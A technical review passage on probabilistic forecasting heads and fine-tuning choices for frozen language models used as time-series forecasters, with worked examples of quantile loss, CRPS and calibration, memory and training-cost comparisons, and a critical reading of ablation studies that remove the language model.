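Reversing the window's normalization rescales these widths too. If the window's standard deviation is 40 megawatts, a predicted $\sigma$ of 0.2 becomes 8 megawatts. A faulty reading that inflates the window's standard deviation will therefore inflate the stated uncertainty, unless the head predicts a smaller $\sigma$.

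### Quantile heads

The $\tau$-quantile is the value that the outcome stays below with probability $\tau$. A quantile head predicts several of these directly, for example at levels 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, and assumes no particular shape for the distribution. Its training loss for a predicted quantile $\hat q$ is the quantile loss, also known as pinball loss:

$$\rho_\tau(y-\hat q) = \max\bigl(\tau(y-\hat q),\; (1-\tau)(\hat q-y)\bigr)$$

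If a 0.9-quantile forecast is 12 and the outcome is 10, the forecast is 2 too high and the quantile loss is 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. If the outcome is 15, the forecast is 3 too low and the loss is 0.9 × 3 = 2.7. Each unit of underprediction therefore adds nine times as much loss as a unit of overprediction. This weighting suits a utility for which a megawatt of shortage costs nine times as much as a megawatt of idle capacity.

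The loss leads to the right quantile because of how its expected value changes with $\hat q$. For a continuous outcome,

$$\frac{d}{d\hat q}\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\rho_\tau(y-\hat q)\bigr] = (1-\tau)\,P(y<\hat q)-\tau\,P(y>\hat q) = P(y<\hat q)-\tau$$

which is zero when the outcome falls below $\hat q$ with probability exactly $\tau$.

A quantile head gives no information beyond its outermost levels, so one trained only up to the 0.9 quantile cannot estimate a one-in-a-hundred peak. Its quantiles may also cross, for example with the 0.9 quantile below the median, because each output has its own weights.

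Wolff and colleagues trained heads to forecast the median and 0.9-quantile of product demand at a large internet retailer. Their encoder joins each product's fixed features to its sales history and cuts the result into patches of 12 time steps, starting a new patch every six. The patches pass through GPT-2, Flan-T5 or MPT-7B, and the head forecasts all horizons at once. Most runs also trained the normalization layers; only those marked "fully frozen" trained only the encoder and head. The table gives quantile losses on a 52-week test period, relative to MQCNN, a convolutional network designed for this task.

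| System | Median | 0.9-quantile |
|---|---|---|
| MQCNN | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Linear layers, no language model | 1.181 | 1.367 |
| GPT-2, linear, fully frozen | 1.164 | 1.403 |
| GPT-2, linear | 1.136 | 1.362 |
| Flan-T5, linear, fully frozen | 1.114 | 1.280 |
| Flan-T5, linear | 1.051 | 1.166 |
| MPT-7B, linear | 1.005 | 1.029 |
| MLPs, no language model | 1.116 | 1.248 |
| GPT-2, MLP | 1.000 | 1.032 |
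| Flan-T5, MLP | 1.004 | 1.039 |
| MPT-7B, MLP | 0.994 | 1.005 |

A frozen language model can improve the median of a forecast without improving its upper edge. In Wolff and colleagues' experiments, fully frozen GPT-2 beat the linear layers alone at the median but was about 3% worse at the 0.9-quantile. Fully frozen Flan-T5 was about 6% better at both. Their conclusion that every version with a language model beats the linear baseline, even when fully frozen, therefore holds for the median but not for the 0.9-quantile.

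The best systems roughly matched MQCNN, and MPT-7B did so after 10 passes through the training data, compared with 100 for the others. However, demand for the products was fairly predictable, and the trained parts are not small. The GPT-2 system trains 37.2 million weights, only about 38,000 of them in the normalization layers.

### A distribution over ordered bins

Roger and colleagues use a categorical head on Qwen3-0.6B. They divide the range from −5 to 5 standard deviations of the window into 1,024 equal bins, the same bins as at the input. For the next time step, the head gives each bin a score, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Adding up the probabilities from the lowest bin gives a cumulative distribution, which can be used to find any quantile.

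A small case with five bins of 20 megawatts, covering 280 to 380, shows the procedure.

| Bin (megawatts) | Probability | Cumulative sum |
|---|---|---|
| 280–300 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 300–320 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 320–340 | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| 340–360 | 0.25 | 0.90 |
| 360–380 | 0.10 | 1.00 |

The cumulative sum reaches 0.9 at 360 megawatts, so that is the 0.9-quantile. The sum passes 0.5 inside the third bin. If the probability is spread evenly within the bin, the median lies 0.25/0.40 of the way across, at 332.5 megawatts. The quantiles cannot cross, because a cumulative sum never decreases as the load rises.

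The usual loss for such a head is cross-entropy, which depends only on the probability given to the correct bin. The loss is the same whether the remaining probability is one bin away or 500 bins away. Roger and colleagues instead compute the quantiles at levels 0.1 to 0.9 and train on quantile loss, which increases with the distance between each quantile and the outcome. The head can represent distributions of any shape within its range, but not outcomes more than five standard deviations from the window's mean.

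### Normalizing flows

A normalizing flow starts from random Gaussian noise $u_0$ and passes it through a chain of invertible functions $f_1,\dots,f_T$ until it has the shape of the forecast distribution. The functions depend on a summary vector $h$ of the input. Because each step is invertible, the likelihood of the actual outcome $y$ has an exact formula:

$$\log p(y\mid h) = \log p(u_0) - \sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\left|\det\frac{\partial f_t}{\partial u_{t-1}}\right|$$

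Here $u_t$ is the result of step $t$, and $u_0$ is the noise that the chain would turn into $y$.

In PaP-NF the summary combines the averaged Llama states with a linear encoding of the raw window. Kim and Hur do not train on the likelihood, however. They pass the transformed noise and the summary through a further network to produce a sample forecast, and train that forecast to match the actual series. If the training loss is squared error, which they do not specify, it works against a realistic spread. For a sample $\hat y$ with mean $m$, drawn independently of the outcome given the input,

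$$\mathbb{E}(y-\hat y)^2 = \mathbb{E}(y-m)^2 + \text{Var}(\hat y)$$

so the loss is lowest when the samples do not vary at all.

At a 24-step horizon, PaP-NF's samples had a CRPS, where lower is better, of 0.103 on ETTh1 and 0.181 on Traffic. DeepAR, a recurrent network with a distribution head, had 0.105 on ETTh1 and 0.100 on Traffic. At 96 steps, PaP-NF's point forecasts had a higher mean squared error on four of its five datasets than Zeng and colleagues report for DLinear.

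It is also unclear how much the language model contributes. On ETTh1 at 720 steps, the mean squared error rose from 0.459 to 0.481 when Kim and Hur removed the Llama summary, and to 0.498 when they gave the Llama architecture random weights. But they report different errors for the complete system in this setting in different tables (0.503, 0.472 and 0.459), and the gap between the highest and lowest is larger than either increase.

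### CRPS

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) compares the forecast's cumulative distribution $F$ with a step at the actual value. It is also twice the quantile loss averaged over all levels:

$$\text{CRPS}(F,y) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\bigl(F(z)-\mathbf{1}[z\ge y]\bigr)^2dz = 2\int_0^1 \rho_\tau\bigl(y-F^{-1}(\tau)\bigr)\,d\tau$$

Researchers usually approximate the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) with a few quantile levels. Suppose the forecast quantiles at 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 are 290, 320 and 360 megawatts and the actual load is 340. The quantile losses are 5, 10 and 2, so the score, which is twice their average, is 11.3. A forecast with all three quantiles at 320 has losses of 2, 10 and 18 and a score of 20, which is its absolute error. CRPS extends absolute error to distributions, and comparing the two indicates how much the spread improves the forecast.

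Roger and colleagues report CRPS and mean absolute error after 128 training steps, an early checkpoint. For forecasts one step ahead, the version with a frozen backbone had a CRPS of 59.6 and a mean absolute error of 66.5, a ratio of 0.90. For forecasts over 64 steps, the ratio was 0.96. Chronos-Bolt, a time-series foundation model, had ratios of 0.79 and 0.77 over the same horizons. At that stage of training, the frozen model's spread therefore added little to its median forecast. Roger and colleagues report that their systems approach the established baselines by training step 4,096 but do not give the full figures for that checkpoint.

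### Calibration

A forecast is calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies. Over 1,000 hours, the load should stay below the 0.9-quantile in about 900. The probabilistic calibration error averages the discrepancy over a set of levels $Q$ and $N$ forecasts:

$$\text{PCE} = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{\tau\in Q}\left|\tau-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[y_n\le\hat q_{n,\tau}]\right|$$

Adler and colleagues loosely treat values below 0.05 as much better than values above 0.15. A related measure is coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside an interval. If a 90% interval covers only 70% of outcomes, the forecaster is overconfident.

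A useful forecast is both well calibrated and sharp, meaning that its intervals are narrow. A utility could issue the same distribution every hour, based on last year's loads, and be well calibrated while ignoring the time of day. CRPS combines calibration and sharpness in one score, so it can hide poor calibration. On a set of glucose measurements, Adler and colleagues found that ARIMA, a classical statistical model, ranked as the best calibrated by a quantile-based version of CRPS but not by calibration error.

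Pooling results across horizons can also hide calibration errors. If the 0.9-quantile covers every outcome on the first day and 80% on the second, it covers 90% overall. *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) proves that the pooled calibration error never exceeds the average of the errors at each horizon. The same paper tests a correction that doesn't change the model. It measures how often each stated level is met in the earliest 20% of forecasts, then uses the results to adjust later forecasts. This reduced the average error in 62% of model-dataset combinations, with the largest gains where calibration had been worst. A developer could apply the same correction to a frozen language model, but would need to set some data aside for it.

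### How much the choice of head matters

He and Zhang (2026), in *Heads, Not Backbones*, put three heads on four forecasting networks: a point head, a Gaussian head and a mixture of four Gaussians. Their main data are monthly S&P 500 returns from 1871 to 2023, which have fat tails (extreme months are more common than a Gaussian implies). To score the point head on CRPS, they added a Gaussian spread to its forecasts, with a fixed width taken from the head's training errors.

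The table shows the reduction in CRPS relative to a reference system, the TimesNet network with a point head. Each figure is an average over networks and horizons, and negative figures mean a worse score. The VIX is an index of expected stock-market volatility.

| Series | Point | Gaussian | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 returns, monthly | −0.09% | +1.18% | +3.59% |
| S&P 500 returns, daily | +0.02% | +0.48% | +0.97% |
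| VIX, daily | −0.08% | −24.40% | +3.84% |
| 10-year Treasury yield, daily | −2.05% | −4.72% | −0.62% |
| Euro–dollar returns, daily | 0.00% | −6.96% | −0.06% |

On the monthly returns, the point head's 90% intervals covered about 96% of outcomes, while the mixture head's covered 88% to 93%. The two heads' squared errors did not differ clearly, so the mixture head improved only the forecast distribution. It did not improve the extreme tail, where its loss at the 1% quantile was 7% higher than the point head's.

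The paper's title overstates the result. Replacing a point head with a mixture head improved CRPS by 3.7 percentage points on average, but with a Gaussian head, the best and worst networks differed by 5.1 points at a one-month horizon. GARCH, a classical volatility model, beat all four networks at one month when combined with a mixture head, but did far worse than them at six months.

Only part of this carries over to frozen language models. With any backbone, a point head with a fixed error width cannot widen its intervals in a crisis. But the size of the effect may not carry over. Monthly returns are almost unpredictable, so most of what can be forecast is their spread, whereas electricity load has a strong daily cycle. He and Zhang also retrained each network together with its head, which is not possible with a frozen backbone. They excluded PatchTST, whose patching frozen language model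 forecasters borrow, because distribution heads failed on it. With a mixture head, its CRPS on daily S&P 500 returns was 65% worse than the reference.

Adler and colleagues ran a test closer to the frozen setting. They took five pretrained time-series foundation models, trained new heads on their internal vectors, and compared the heads on six datasets. Quantile, Student-t and mixture heads had very similar calibration errors. Gaussian heads were consistently underconfident, with intervals that were too wide. This suggests avoiding a single Gaussian and otherwise choosing whichever head is most convenient. But these backbones were trained on numerical series, with a loss that rewards a realistic spread. A language model has had no such training, so its vectors may contain less information about how uncertain a numerical forecast should be.

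### Do a language model's hidden states contain uncertainty?

Published work on frozen language models has barely tested the uncertainty in their forecasts against real outcomes. Neither *One Fits All* nor *Time-LLM* gives a distribution. Roger and colleagues, Kim and Hur, and Wolff and colleagues train heads that express uncertainty, but none of them reports coverage or calibration error. Kim and Hur call their forecasts calibrated based on one plot, in which the intervals contain most of the points that a baseline got badly wrong, but intervals that are much too wide would also contain those points.

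Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*. They gave a frozen Llama-2-7B series written as text and had it generate the next number 100 times. They then trained a small network, called a probe, to predict seven quantiles of those 100 answers from the hidden states at the last input position, before the model had generated any digit. The probe combines the hidden states of the last eight layers. It first estimates the number's order of magnitude and then its value on that scale.

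On synthetic series, the probe's 90% intervals contained about 91% of the model's answers. A similar probe for the mean predicted the true next value about as well as averaging 20 to 25 generated answers. So the hidden states encode the spread of the model's predictions, and a trained head can extract it in one pass.

These intervals estimate the range of Llama's forecasts rather than the range of actual outcomes, so if Llama is overconfident about a series, an accurate probe will be overconfident too. In input-output tuning, the distribution head is instead trained on actual outcomes. The hidden states it receives may also contain different information, because the language model's input is patches from an encoder rather than the digits Piskorz and colleagues used.

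The probe also transferred poorly to new kinds of data. On real series, its 90% intervals covered 88.5% of the model's answers when it had trained on other series from the same datasets, 82.1% when it had trained on different datasets, and 67.7% when it had trained only on synthetic series. Piskorz and colleagues suspect that differences in scale are the main reason, since the generated values ranged from thousandths to ten trillion. Systems that normalize each window would largely avoid that problem.

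## What is trained, and what does freezing save?

Freezing the backbone saves most of the memory needed to train a large language model, but only about a third of the computation. The input encoder comes before the frozen layers, so training it still requires running every window forward through the whole model and passing gradients back. The effect on accuracy is less clear. In one small study, freezing greatly improved the forecast, but in broader comparisons full fine-tuning was usually slightly more accurate.

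### One training step

In each step, the utility's system forecasts a batch of windows and compares the results with the actual load, which gives a loss $L$. It then works backwards from the head to find the gradient, meaning how $L$ would change with each trained weight. Suppose a layer multiplies its input $x$ by a matrix $W$ to get $y$, and the calculation has already reached $g = \partial L/\partial y$. Two products follow:

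$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x} = W^{\top}g \qquad\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial W} = g\,x^{\top}$$

The left product carries the gradient to the previous layer, and the right one is used to update $W$. Freezing $W$ makes the right product unnecessary, but the left one is still needed in every layer because the gradient must pass through them all to reach the input encoder.

For each weight and each position in the sequence, the forward pass takes about two arithmetic operations, and each of the two products in the backward pass takes about two more. Full fine-tuning therefore needs about six operations, while input-output tuning needs about four because it skips the product that computes gradients for the frozen weights.

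The system must also keep many intermediate values, called activations, from the forward pass. Backpropagating through a frozen matrix does not require its input $x$, since $W^{\top}g$ does not contain $x$. But the derivatives of attention, normalization and the nonlinear function in the feed-forward layer depend on the values that passed through them, so the system must store those values even when the model's weights are frozen.

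### Memory for a seven-billion-parameter model

The large memory saving comes from the optimizer, the algorithm that updates the weights. The usual choice, AdamW, keeps running averages of the gradient and the squared gradient for every trained weight. A common setup also keeps a 32-bit copy of each trained weight, because 16-bit numbers would round away small updates. The table compares full fine-tuning to training 6.6 million weights with the backbone frozen, the number Jin and colleagues report for *Time-LLM*.

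| Stored item | Bytes per weight | Full fine-tuning | Frozen backbone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit weights | 2 | 14 GB | 14 GB |
| Gradients | 2 | 14 GB | 0.01 GB |
| 32-bit copy of trained weights | 4 | 28 GB | 0.03 GB |
| Optimizer averages | 8 | 56 GB | 0.05 GB |
| Total before activations | 16 if trained, 2 if frozen | 112 GB | 14.1 GB |

Activations add about 4 MB per position, if each of the model's 32 layers stores about 15 vectors of 4,096 numbers at two bytes per number. A batch of 32 windows from ETTh1, with seven variables and 24 patches per variable, has 5,376 positions, so its activations need about 21 GB. This brings the total to roughly 133 GB for full fine-tuning and 35 GB for the frozen model. Freezing therefore reduces memory by a factor of about four, compared with eight before activations are counted. A text prompt of 120 tokens before each series would multiply the activation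 memory by six.

A developer can reduce activation memory by storing only each layer's input and recomputing the rest during the backward pass. This brings it down to about 1.4 GB in this example, but the extra forward pass increases a frozen model's computation by half.

Freezing saves more weight memory in larger models. *OpenTSLM TeeMoE* (2026) adapts a frozen Qwen model with 27 billion parameters, using 16-bit computation for the backbone and 32-bit numbers for the trained weights and optimizer state. At 2 bytes per parameter, the frozen weights take 54 GB. Full fine-tuning, at 16 bytes per parameter, would need 432 GB, not counting activations.

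### Training only the head

If the encoder is also fixed, training doesn't require backpropagation through the backbone. The backbone's output for a given window then never changes, so a developer can compute it once and train the head on the saved vectors.

ETTh1 has about 8,500 training windows, each with seven variables, which gives about 59,500 sequences. At two bytes per number, saving GPT-2's last vector for each sequence takes 91 MB, and saving all 24 vectors takes 2.2 GB. After one pass through the language model, each further round of training takes no more computation than fitting a small regression.

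The drawback is that the fixed encoder must already produce useful inputs. Text input meets this condition, and Piskorz and colleagues used it for their probe, which read the hidden states of a model given digits as text. A patch encoder with random weights gives the language model arbitrary vectors, and training the head cannot correct them.

Head-only training is also a way to compare backbones. *OliO* (2026) attaches the same kind of linear head to each of its frozen forecasting networks, which were pretrained on numerical series, so differences in error reflect the pretraining. The two pretraining methods it compares differed by only 0.6% in average mean squared error.

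A system can also cache only some of the frozen model's outputs. *Deep TPC* (Bellos, Premkumar and colleagues, 2026) gives a frozen GPT-2 short descriptions of the dates each series covers. It runs each description through the model once and reuses the resulting vector throughout training. It cannot do the same for the patches, because their encoder changes at every step.

### From the head to the whole model

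The table lists the number of trained weights for the smallest GPT-2 with patches of eight values, a 48-step horizon and a linear head on the last position. Every row except the first and last includes the encoder, its normalization and the head, plus the part named in that row.

| What training updates | Trained weights | Gradients cross the backbone |
|---|---|---|
| Head only | 36,912 | No |
| Encoder and head (input-output tuning) | 45,360 | Yes |
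| Plus the backbone's layer norms and position vectors | 870,192 | Yes |
| Plus one adapter after the backbone | 193,680 | Yes |
| Plus LoRA of rank 8 on the attention matrices | 487,728 | Yes |
| Everything (full fine-tuning) | about 124 million | Yes |

The methods between the first and last rows use nearly the same computing resources per step, even though their weight counts differ by a factor of up to 19. Most of the third row's weights belong to position vectors that a short window never uses.

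The adapter in the table is a small network that adds a correction to each output vector $h$ of the backbone:

$$\tilde h = h + W_2\,\text{GELU}(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$$

Here $W_1$ shrinks the vector from 768 numbers to 96, GELU is a smooth nonlinear function, and $W_2$ expands the result back to 768. The adapter changes what the head receives but not how the frozen layers process the patches. Bellos and colleagues instead insert modules between GPT-2's layers, so the modules can affect the layers that follow. Their system trains up to half as many weights as full fine-tuning, so freezing the backbone can still leave many weights to train.

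LoRA replaces $Wx$ with $Wx + BAx$, where $A$ has $r$ rows and $B$ has $r$ columns. For a 768 by 768 matrix and a rank $r$ of 8, it trains 12,288 weights instead of 589,824. LoRA changes the processing inside the layers, which may be why Roger and colleagues found that language pretraining sped up training more with LoRA or full fine-tuning than with input-output tuning. After training, a developer can add $BA$ to $W$, so LoRA doesn't have to slow the forecasts, whereas an adapter remains an extra step.

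### A small study that favors freezing

Kumavat and colleagues compared several of these methods on GPT-2. Their default system trains the patch projection, the head, 1,536 weights in a normalization layer, and 148,320 in the adapter. These add up to 193,680 weights, slightly below the 197,000 they report. Two more normalization layers of 1,536 weights each would account for the difference, but they do not mention any.

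The comparison uses the oil temperature from the first 5,000 hours of ETTh1, with 80% of the data for training, a window of 192 hours and a horizon of 48 hours. The table shows the errors as MASE, including those of two simple methods on the same hours.

| Version | Share of weights trained | MASE |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen, default adapter | 0.16% | 0.386 |
| Frozen, adapter four times as wide | 0.51% | 0.271 |
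| Frozen, no adapter | about 0.04% | 1.065 |
| Last two layers also trained | 11.53% | 0.423 |
| Full fine-tuning | 100% | 1.011 |
| Repeating the last value | – | 0.388 |
| Seasonal naive forecast | – | 1.009 |

Kumavat and colleagues conclude that freezing the backbone and adding a light adapter is better than full fine-tuning. However, each score comes from a single 48-hour forecast, starting where the training data end, with one random seed. The oil temperature stayed close to its last value over those two days, so the default system did no better than repeating that value, and any version that tended to predict a flat line would have scored well.

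Another result in the same paper suggests that these scores are unstable. In an experiment that varied the amount of training data, the system trained on all of ETTh1's data had a MASE of 0.837, not 0.386. Kumavat and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy, which is 12 times the gap between the frozen system and the one with two trained layers.

The learning rate may also have put full fine-tuning at a disadvantage. It controls the size of each update, and a rate that suits new layers can damage pretrained ones. Kumavat and colleagues report a rate of 0.0002 for their system but no separate rate for full fine-tuning.

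The version without an adapter is the only true input-output tuning in the table, and its error was almost three times that of repeating the last value. This would be a serious result if it held over many forecasts. However, the default head is linear, so removing the adapter also removes the only trained nonlinear part. An MLP head improved the default system from 0.386 to 0.354, but Kumavat and colleagues do not report a version with that head and no adapter.

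The gap between patches and digits written as text was much larger. On ETTh1 the MASE was 0.386 with patches and 3.84 with text, and on ETTm1 it was 0.229 and 0.90. The system did not cut off any inputs, so missing readings do not explain the difference. An error ten times that of repeating the last value suggests that the text version had barely learned the task. The result favors patches, but it is too extreme to show how well a properly trained text version would do.

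The default system's overall rank behind PatchTST and DLinear also rests on little data. The system came third of eight methods at horizons of 24 and 48 steps and fourth at 96. All the forecasts for a dataset start at the same point, so the 63 combinations of dataset, window and horizon come from only seven stretches of data.

In Kumavat and colleagues' results on ETTm1 with a 48-step horizon, lengthening the window from 96 to 336 steps raised the MASE from 0.202 to 0.839. This contradicts their statement that longer windows never severely harm their system.

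### Broader tests that favor full fine-tuning

In *UniTime*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2024) found the opposite order, with much smaller differences. They trained one system on eight datasets together, using six layers of GPT-2 and a sentence describing each dataset. The table gives the mean squared error on each test set, averaged over four horizons.

| Dataset | Full fine-tuning | Norms and positions | Fully frozen |
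|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 | 0.442 | 0.438 | 0.444 |
| ETTh2 | 0.378 | 0.378 | 0.378 |
| ETTm1 | 0.385 | 0.391 | 0.398 |
| ETTm2 | 0.293 | 0.295 | 0.297 |
| Electricity | 0.216 | 0.220 | 0.224 |
| Weather | 0.253 | 0.260 | 0.262 |
| Exchange | 0.364 | 0.376 | 0.373 |
| Influenza | 2.137 | 2.286 | 2.481 |

Freezing the whole backbone raised the error by less than 4% on seven datasets and by 16% on influenza. Training the normalization layers and position vectors recovered part of the loss on most datasets. The influenza result is surprising because that dataset has only about 600 training windows, and freezing should reduce overfitting. Joint training may explain it, since training on the other seven datasets also limits how far the model can adapt to influenza alone.

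Liu and colleagues place a trained two-layer transformer between the frozen GPT-2 and the final linear layer, which alone has about 9.4 million weights. These added parts can combine information from different times and make up for what the frozen layers fail to do, so the small loss does not show that a frozen GPT-2 can forecast by itself.

Bellos and colleagues made a comparison with a simpler head. They started from AutoTimes, a forecaster that keeps the language model frozen and adds date information to the patch vectors. They fine-tuned its GPT-2 backbone in three ways. The figures are again mean squared errors averaged over four horizons.

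| Version | ETTh1 | ETTm1 | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoTimes, frozen | 0.409 | 0.358 | 0.243 |
| AutoTimes, LoRA | 0.408 | 0.358 | 0.232 |
| AutoTimes, some attention layers trained | 0.407 | 0.365 | 0.234 |
| AutoTimes, full fine-tuning | 0.404 | 0.357 | 0.235 |
| Deep TPC, frozen with inserted modules | 0.399 | 0.346 | 0.230 |

Full fine-tuning lowered the error by 0.3% to 3.3%, and LoRA did about as well. The system with inserted modules had the lowest errors, but it also processes the dates differently, so freezing alone does not explain its lead. On ETTh1, full fine-tuning did not come close to failing as badly as Kumavat and colleagues observed, so their result probably reflects their setup or the single test forecast rather than a general weakness of full fine-tuning.

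Qiu and colleagues also found that full fine-tuning worked best, ahead of LoRA and of training only the normalization layers and position vectors. They compared these options in their system with plain patches and an added router that lets patches skip the language model, but did not include a fully frozen version. Their frozen system with aligned patches had a lower average error than the fine-tuned plain-patch system, at 0.471 against 0.491 on familiar datasets and 0.524 against 0.548 on new ones.

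The amount of data may explain part of the disagreement. Kumavat and colleagues had at most 4,000 hours of one series for training, too little to adjust 124 million weights safely, while Qiu and colleagues had billions of observations. No one has varied the amount of data while comparing all these methods on one system. For now, a developer with a large dataset and enough memory can expect a gain of at most a few percent from full fine-tuning, and LoRA may provide much of that gain.

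### Training time in practice

Training with a language model, even a frozen one, is far slower than training a small network. *Are Language Models Actually Useful for Time Series Forecasting?* found that removing the language model seldom hurt accuracy. It also gives total training times for a 96-step horizon. The weight counts include frozen weights.

| System and dataset | Weights, with language model | Time | Weights, without it | Time |
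|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Time-LLM*, ETTh1 | 6,652 million | 181 min | 0.198 million | 0.99 min |
| *Time-LLM*, Weather | 6,642 million | 3,003 min | 0.198 million | 1.91 min |
| *One Fits All*, ETTh1 | 85 million | 7.36 min | 3 million | 0.27 min |
| *One Fits All*, Weather | 86 million | 152 min | 4 million | 16 min |
| CALF, ETTh1 | 180 million | 3.28 min | 8 million | 0.35 min |
| CALF, Weather | 180 million | 12 min | 8 million | 2.32 min |

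*Time-LLM* took 3,003 minutes, or about 50 hours, on Weather and three hours on ETTh1. Weather has three times as many variables and about four times as many training windows, and *Time-LLM* runs each variable through the language model separately.

The ratio of roughly 1,600 to 1 on Weather overstates the effect of removing the language model alone. The smaller version has only 0.198 million weights, so it must also lack most of *Time-LLM*'s trained parts, which have about 6.4 million weights on ETTh1. Removing only the language model makes a training step on ETTh1 about 11 times as fast (0.05 seconds instead of 0.52) and cuts memory use from about 34 GB to 4 GB.

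CALF shows that the number of trained weights doesn't reliably predict training time. It trains LoRA corrections in a model with twice as many weights as *One Fits All*, yet training on the Weather dataset took 12 minutes, compared with 152 for *One Fits All*. This is probably because CALF turns each variable's whole window into one position, while *One Fits All* processes a separate sequence of patches for every variable.

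Freezing does not make forecasts faster either, because every forecast still runs through the full backbone. On average, *Time-LLM* took 28 times as long per forecast as the versions without its language model. The ratio was 2.3 for *One Fits All* and 1.2 for CALF.

Freezing the backbone saves storage when one organization needs many forecasters. If a utility serves 100 towns and fully fine-tunes a seven-billion-parameter model for each, it must store 1.4 TB of weights. With a frozen backbone, it stores one 14 GB copy and 100 small sets of trained parts, each with 6.6 million weights that take up about 26 MB. The forecasters can also share one copy of the backbone in memory.

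## Does accuracy fall when the language model is removed?

Accuracy usually doesn't fall on the standard benchmarks. When researchers remove the language model from a forecaster and retrain the rest, the error typically changes by less than 5%, and it falls slightly more often than it rises. The language model is therefore unnecessary on those datasets. It might still be useful on other data, since the trained parts can fit most of these datasets without help.

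### Three systems with and without their language models

Tan, Merrill and colleagues started the dispute in 2024 with *Are Language Models Actually Useful for Time Series Forecasting?*. They reran the published code of *Time-LLM*, *One Fits All* and CALF, then trained three versions of each system without the language model. The first version passes the encoder's vectors straight to the output head. The second puts a single attention layer between the encoder and the head, and the third uses a single transformer block there, which also has a feed-forward layer. The attention layer and the transformer block start from random weights and train along with the other parts.

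Only *Time-LLM* keeps its whole backbone frozen. CALF forecasts with its LoRA-adapted branch and uses its frozen copy only to guide training. The results for CALF and *One Fits All* are therefore for lightly tuned language models.

The tests cover the eight datasets in the table and five others: exchange rates, COVID-19 deaths, New York taxi rides, British cash-machine withdrawals and American economic indicators. The figures are mean squared errors averaged over four forecast horizons, both with the language model and with it removed without a replacement.

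| Dataset | Time-LLM | Removed | CALF | Removed | One Fits All | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 | 0.417 | 0.405 | 0.431 | 0.436 | 0.417 | 0.417 |
| ETTh2 | 0.360 | 0.345 | 0.351 | 0.352 | 0.353 | 0.356 |
| ETTm1 | 0.356 | 0.350 | 0.396 | 0.397 | 0.362 | 0.358 |
| ETTm2 | 0.260 | 0.252 | 0.283 | 0.282 | 0.253 | 0.255 |
| Influenza | 2.017 | 1.956 | 1.699 | 1.639 | 1.871 | 1.960 |
| Weather | 0.243 | 0.243 | 0.251 | 0.257 | 0.226 | 0.245 |
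| Traffic | 0.421 | 0.428 | 0.443 | 0.439 | 0.420 | 0.439 |
| Electricity | 0.164 | 0.171 | 0.175 | 0.174 | 0.169 | 0.165 |

In 23 of these 24 comparisons, removing the language model changed the error by less than 5%. The exception was *One Fits All* on Weather, where the error rose by 8%. The changes were larger on some of the added datasets. Removal lowered the error by 5% to 10% on exchange rates and by 6% to 12% on cash withdrawals, but raised it by 4% to 8% on taxi rides.

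Tan and colleagues summarize their results as win counts, using both squared and absolute error on each of the 13 datasets. The replacements beat *Time-LLM* in 26 of 26 comparisons, CALF in 22 and *One Fits All* in 19. These counts overstate the replacements' advantage, because a replacement wins whenever the best of the three beats the language model. If all four versions were equally good, the best replacement would still win three times in four by chance, or about 19.5 times in 26. At individual horizons, the replacements won 35, 31 and 29 of 40 comparisons, compared with 30 expected by chance.

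Comparing the language model with one replacement at a time avoids this problem. Each pair of numbers in the next table gives the number of datasets on which the replacement had the lower mean squared error, followed by the number on which the language model did. The counts leave out ties.

| System | Nothing | Attention layer | Transformer block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-LLM | 8–4 | 9–3 | 9–3 |
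| CALF | 8–5 | 4–7 | 9–4 |
| One Fits All | 6–6 | 5–7 | 4–9 |

Every replacement beat *Time-LLM*, the fully frozen system, on most datasets, so the case for using a language model is weakest for that system. *One Fits All* did slightly better with its language model than with either kind of small layer. The results support the claim that these systems seldom need a language model, but not the claim that removing it generally improves them.

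Tan and colleagues also built a forecaster, PAttn, from the components that seemed to matter: window normalization, patches, one attention layer and a linear head. On the smaller datasets, PAttn came first or second 34 times, compared with 33 times for the three language model systems combined, even though the comparison used the errors published in those systems' original papers.

### How fair the comparison is

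*Time-LLM*'s mean squared error was higher in Tan and colleagues' reruns than in the original paper, by 2% to 9% on seven datasets and by 41% on influenza. The best replacement beat the published figures on only two of the eight datasets, ETTh1 and Weather. But the published figures look like the outlier, because when Zheng and colleagues reran *Time-LLM*, their errors were within 4% of Tan and colleagues' on seven datasets and 8% lower on influenza. They used smaller batches than the original, so their settings may explain part of the gap.

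The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) calls the evidence from removal tests mixed. It says a fair test must keep the encoder, normalization, preprocessing, tuning budget and random seeds the same, because otherwise it compares two different systems. It also says researchers should report an interval for the difference between the paired versions.

The experiments by Tan and colleagues don't fully meet these conditions. They changed the learning rate or batch size for some of the smaller versions. When they removed the language model from *Time-LLM*, they also removed the module that builds text prototypes.

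Some of the smaller version's advantage in Tan and colleagues' tests may come from removing the prototype module along with the language model. That version was more accurate than the full *Time-LLM* on five of eight datasets and less accurate on two. When Zheng and colleagues removed only the language model and kept the prototype module, the full *Time-LLM* was more accurate on five of the same eight datasets. The differences are small in both studies, though, and neither repeated the training enough times to rule out chance.

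### Random weights in place of pretrained ones

Removing a backbone takes away both its pretrained weights and its layers. To isolate the effect of the weights, Tan and colleagues kept CALF's architecture and replaced the pretrained weights with random ones. They tested both versions on eight datasets, with and without further training of the backbone, and scored them with two error measures.

The version with random weights and full training had the lowest error in 8 of 16 cases, the frozen pretrained version in 5, and the pretrained version with LoRA in 3. Tan and colleagues conclude that pretraining on text helps very little. But training updated all the weights in the random version and only the LoRA corrections in the pretrained LoRA version, so pretraining is not the only difference between them.

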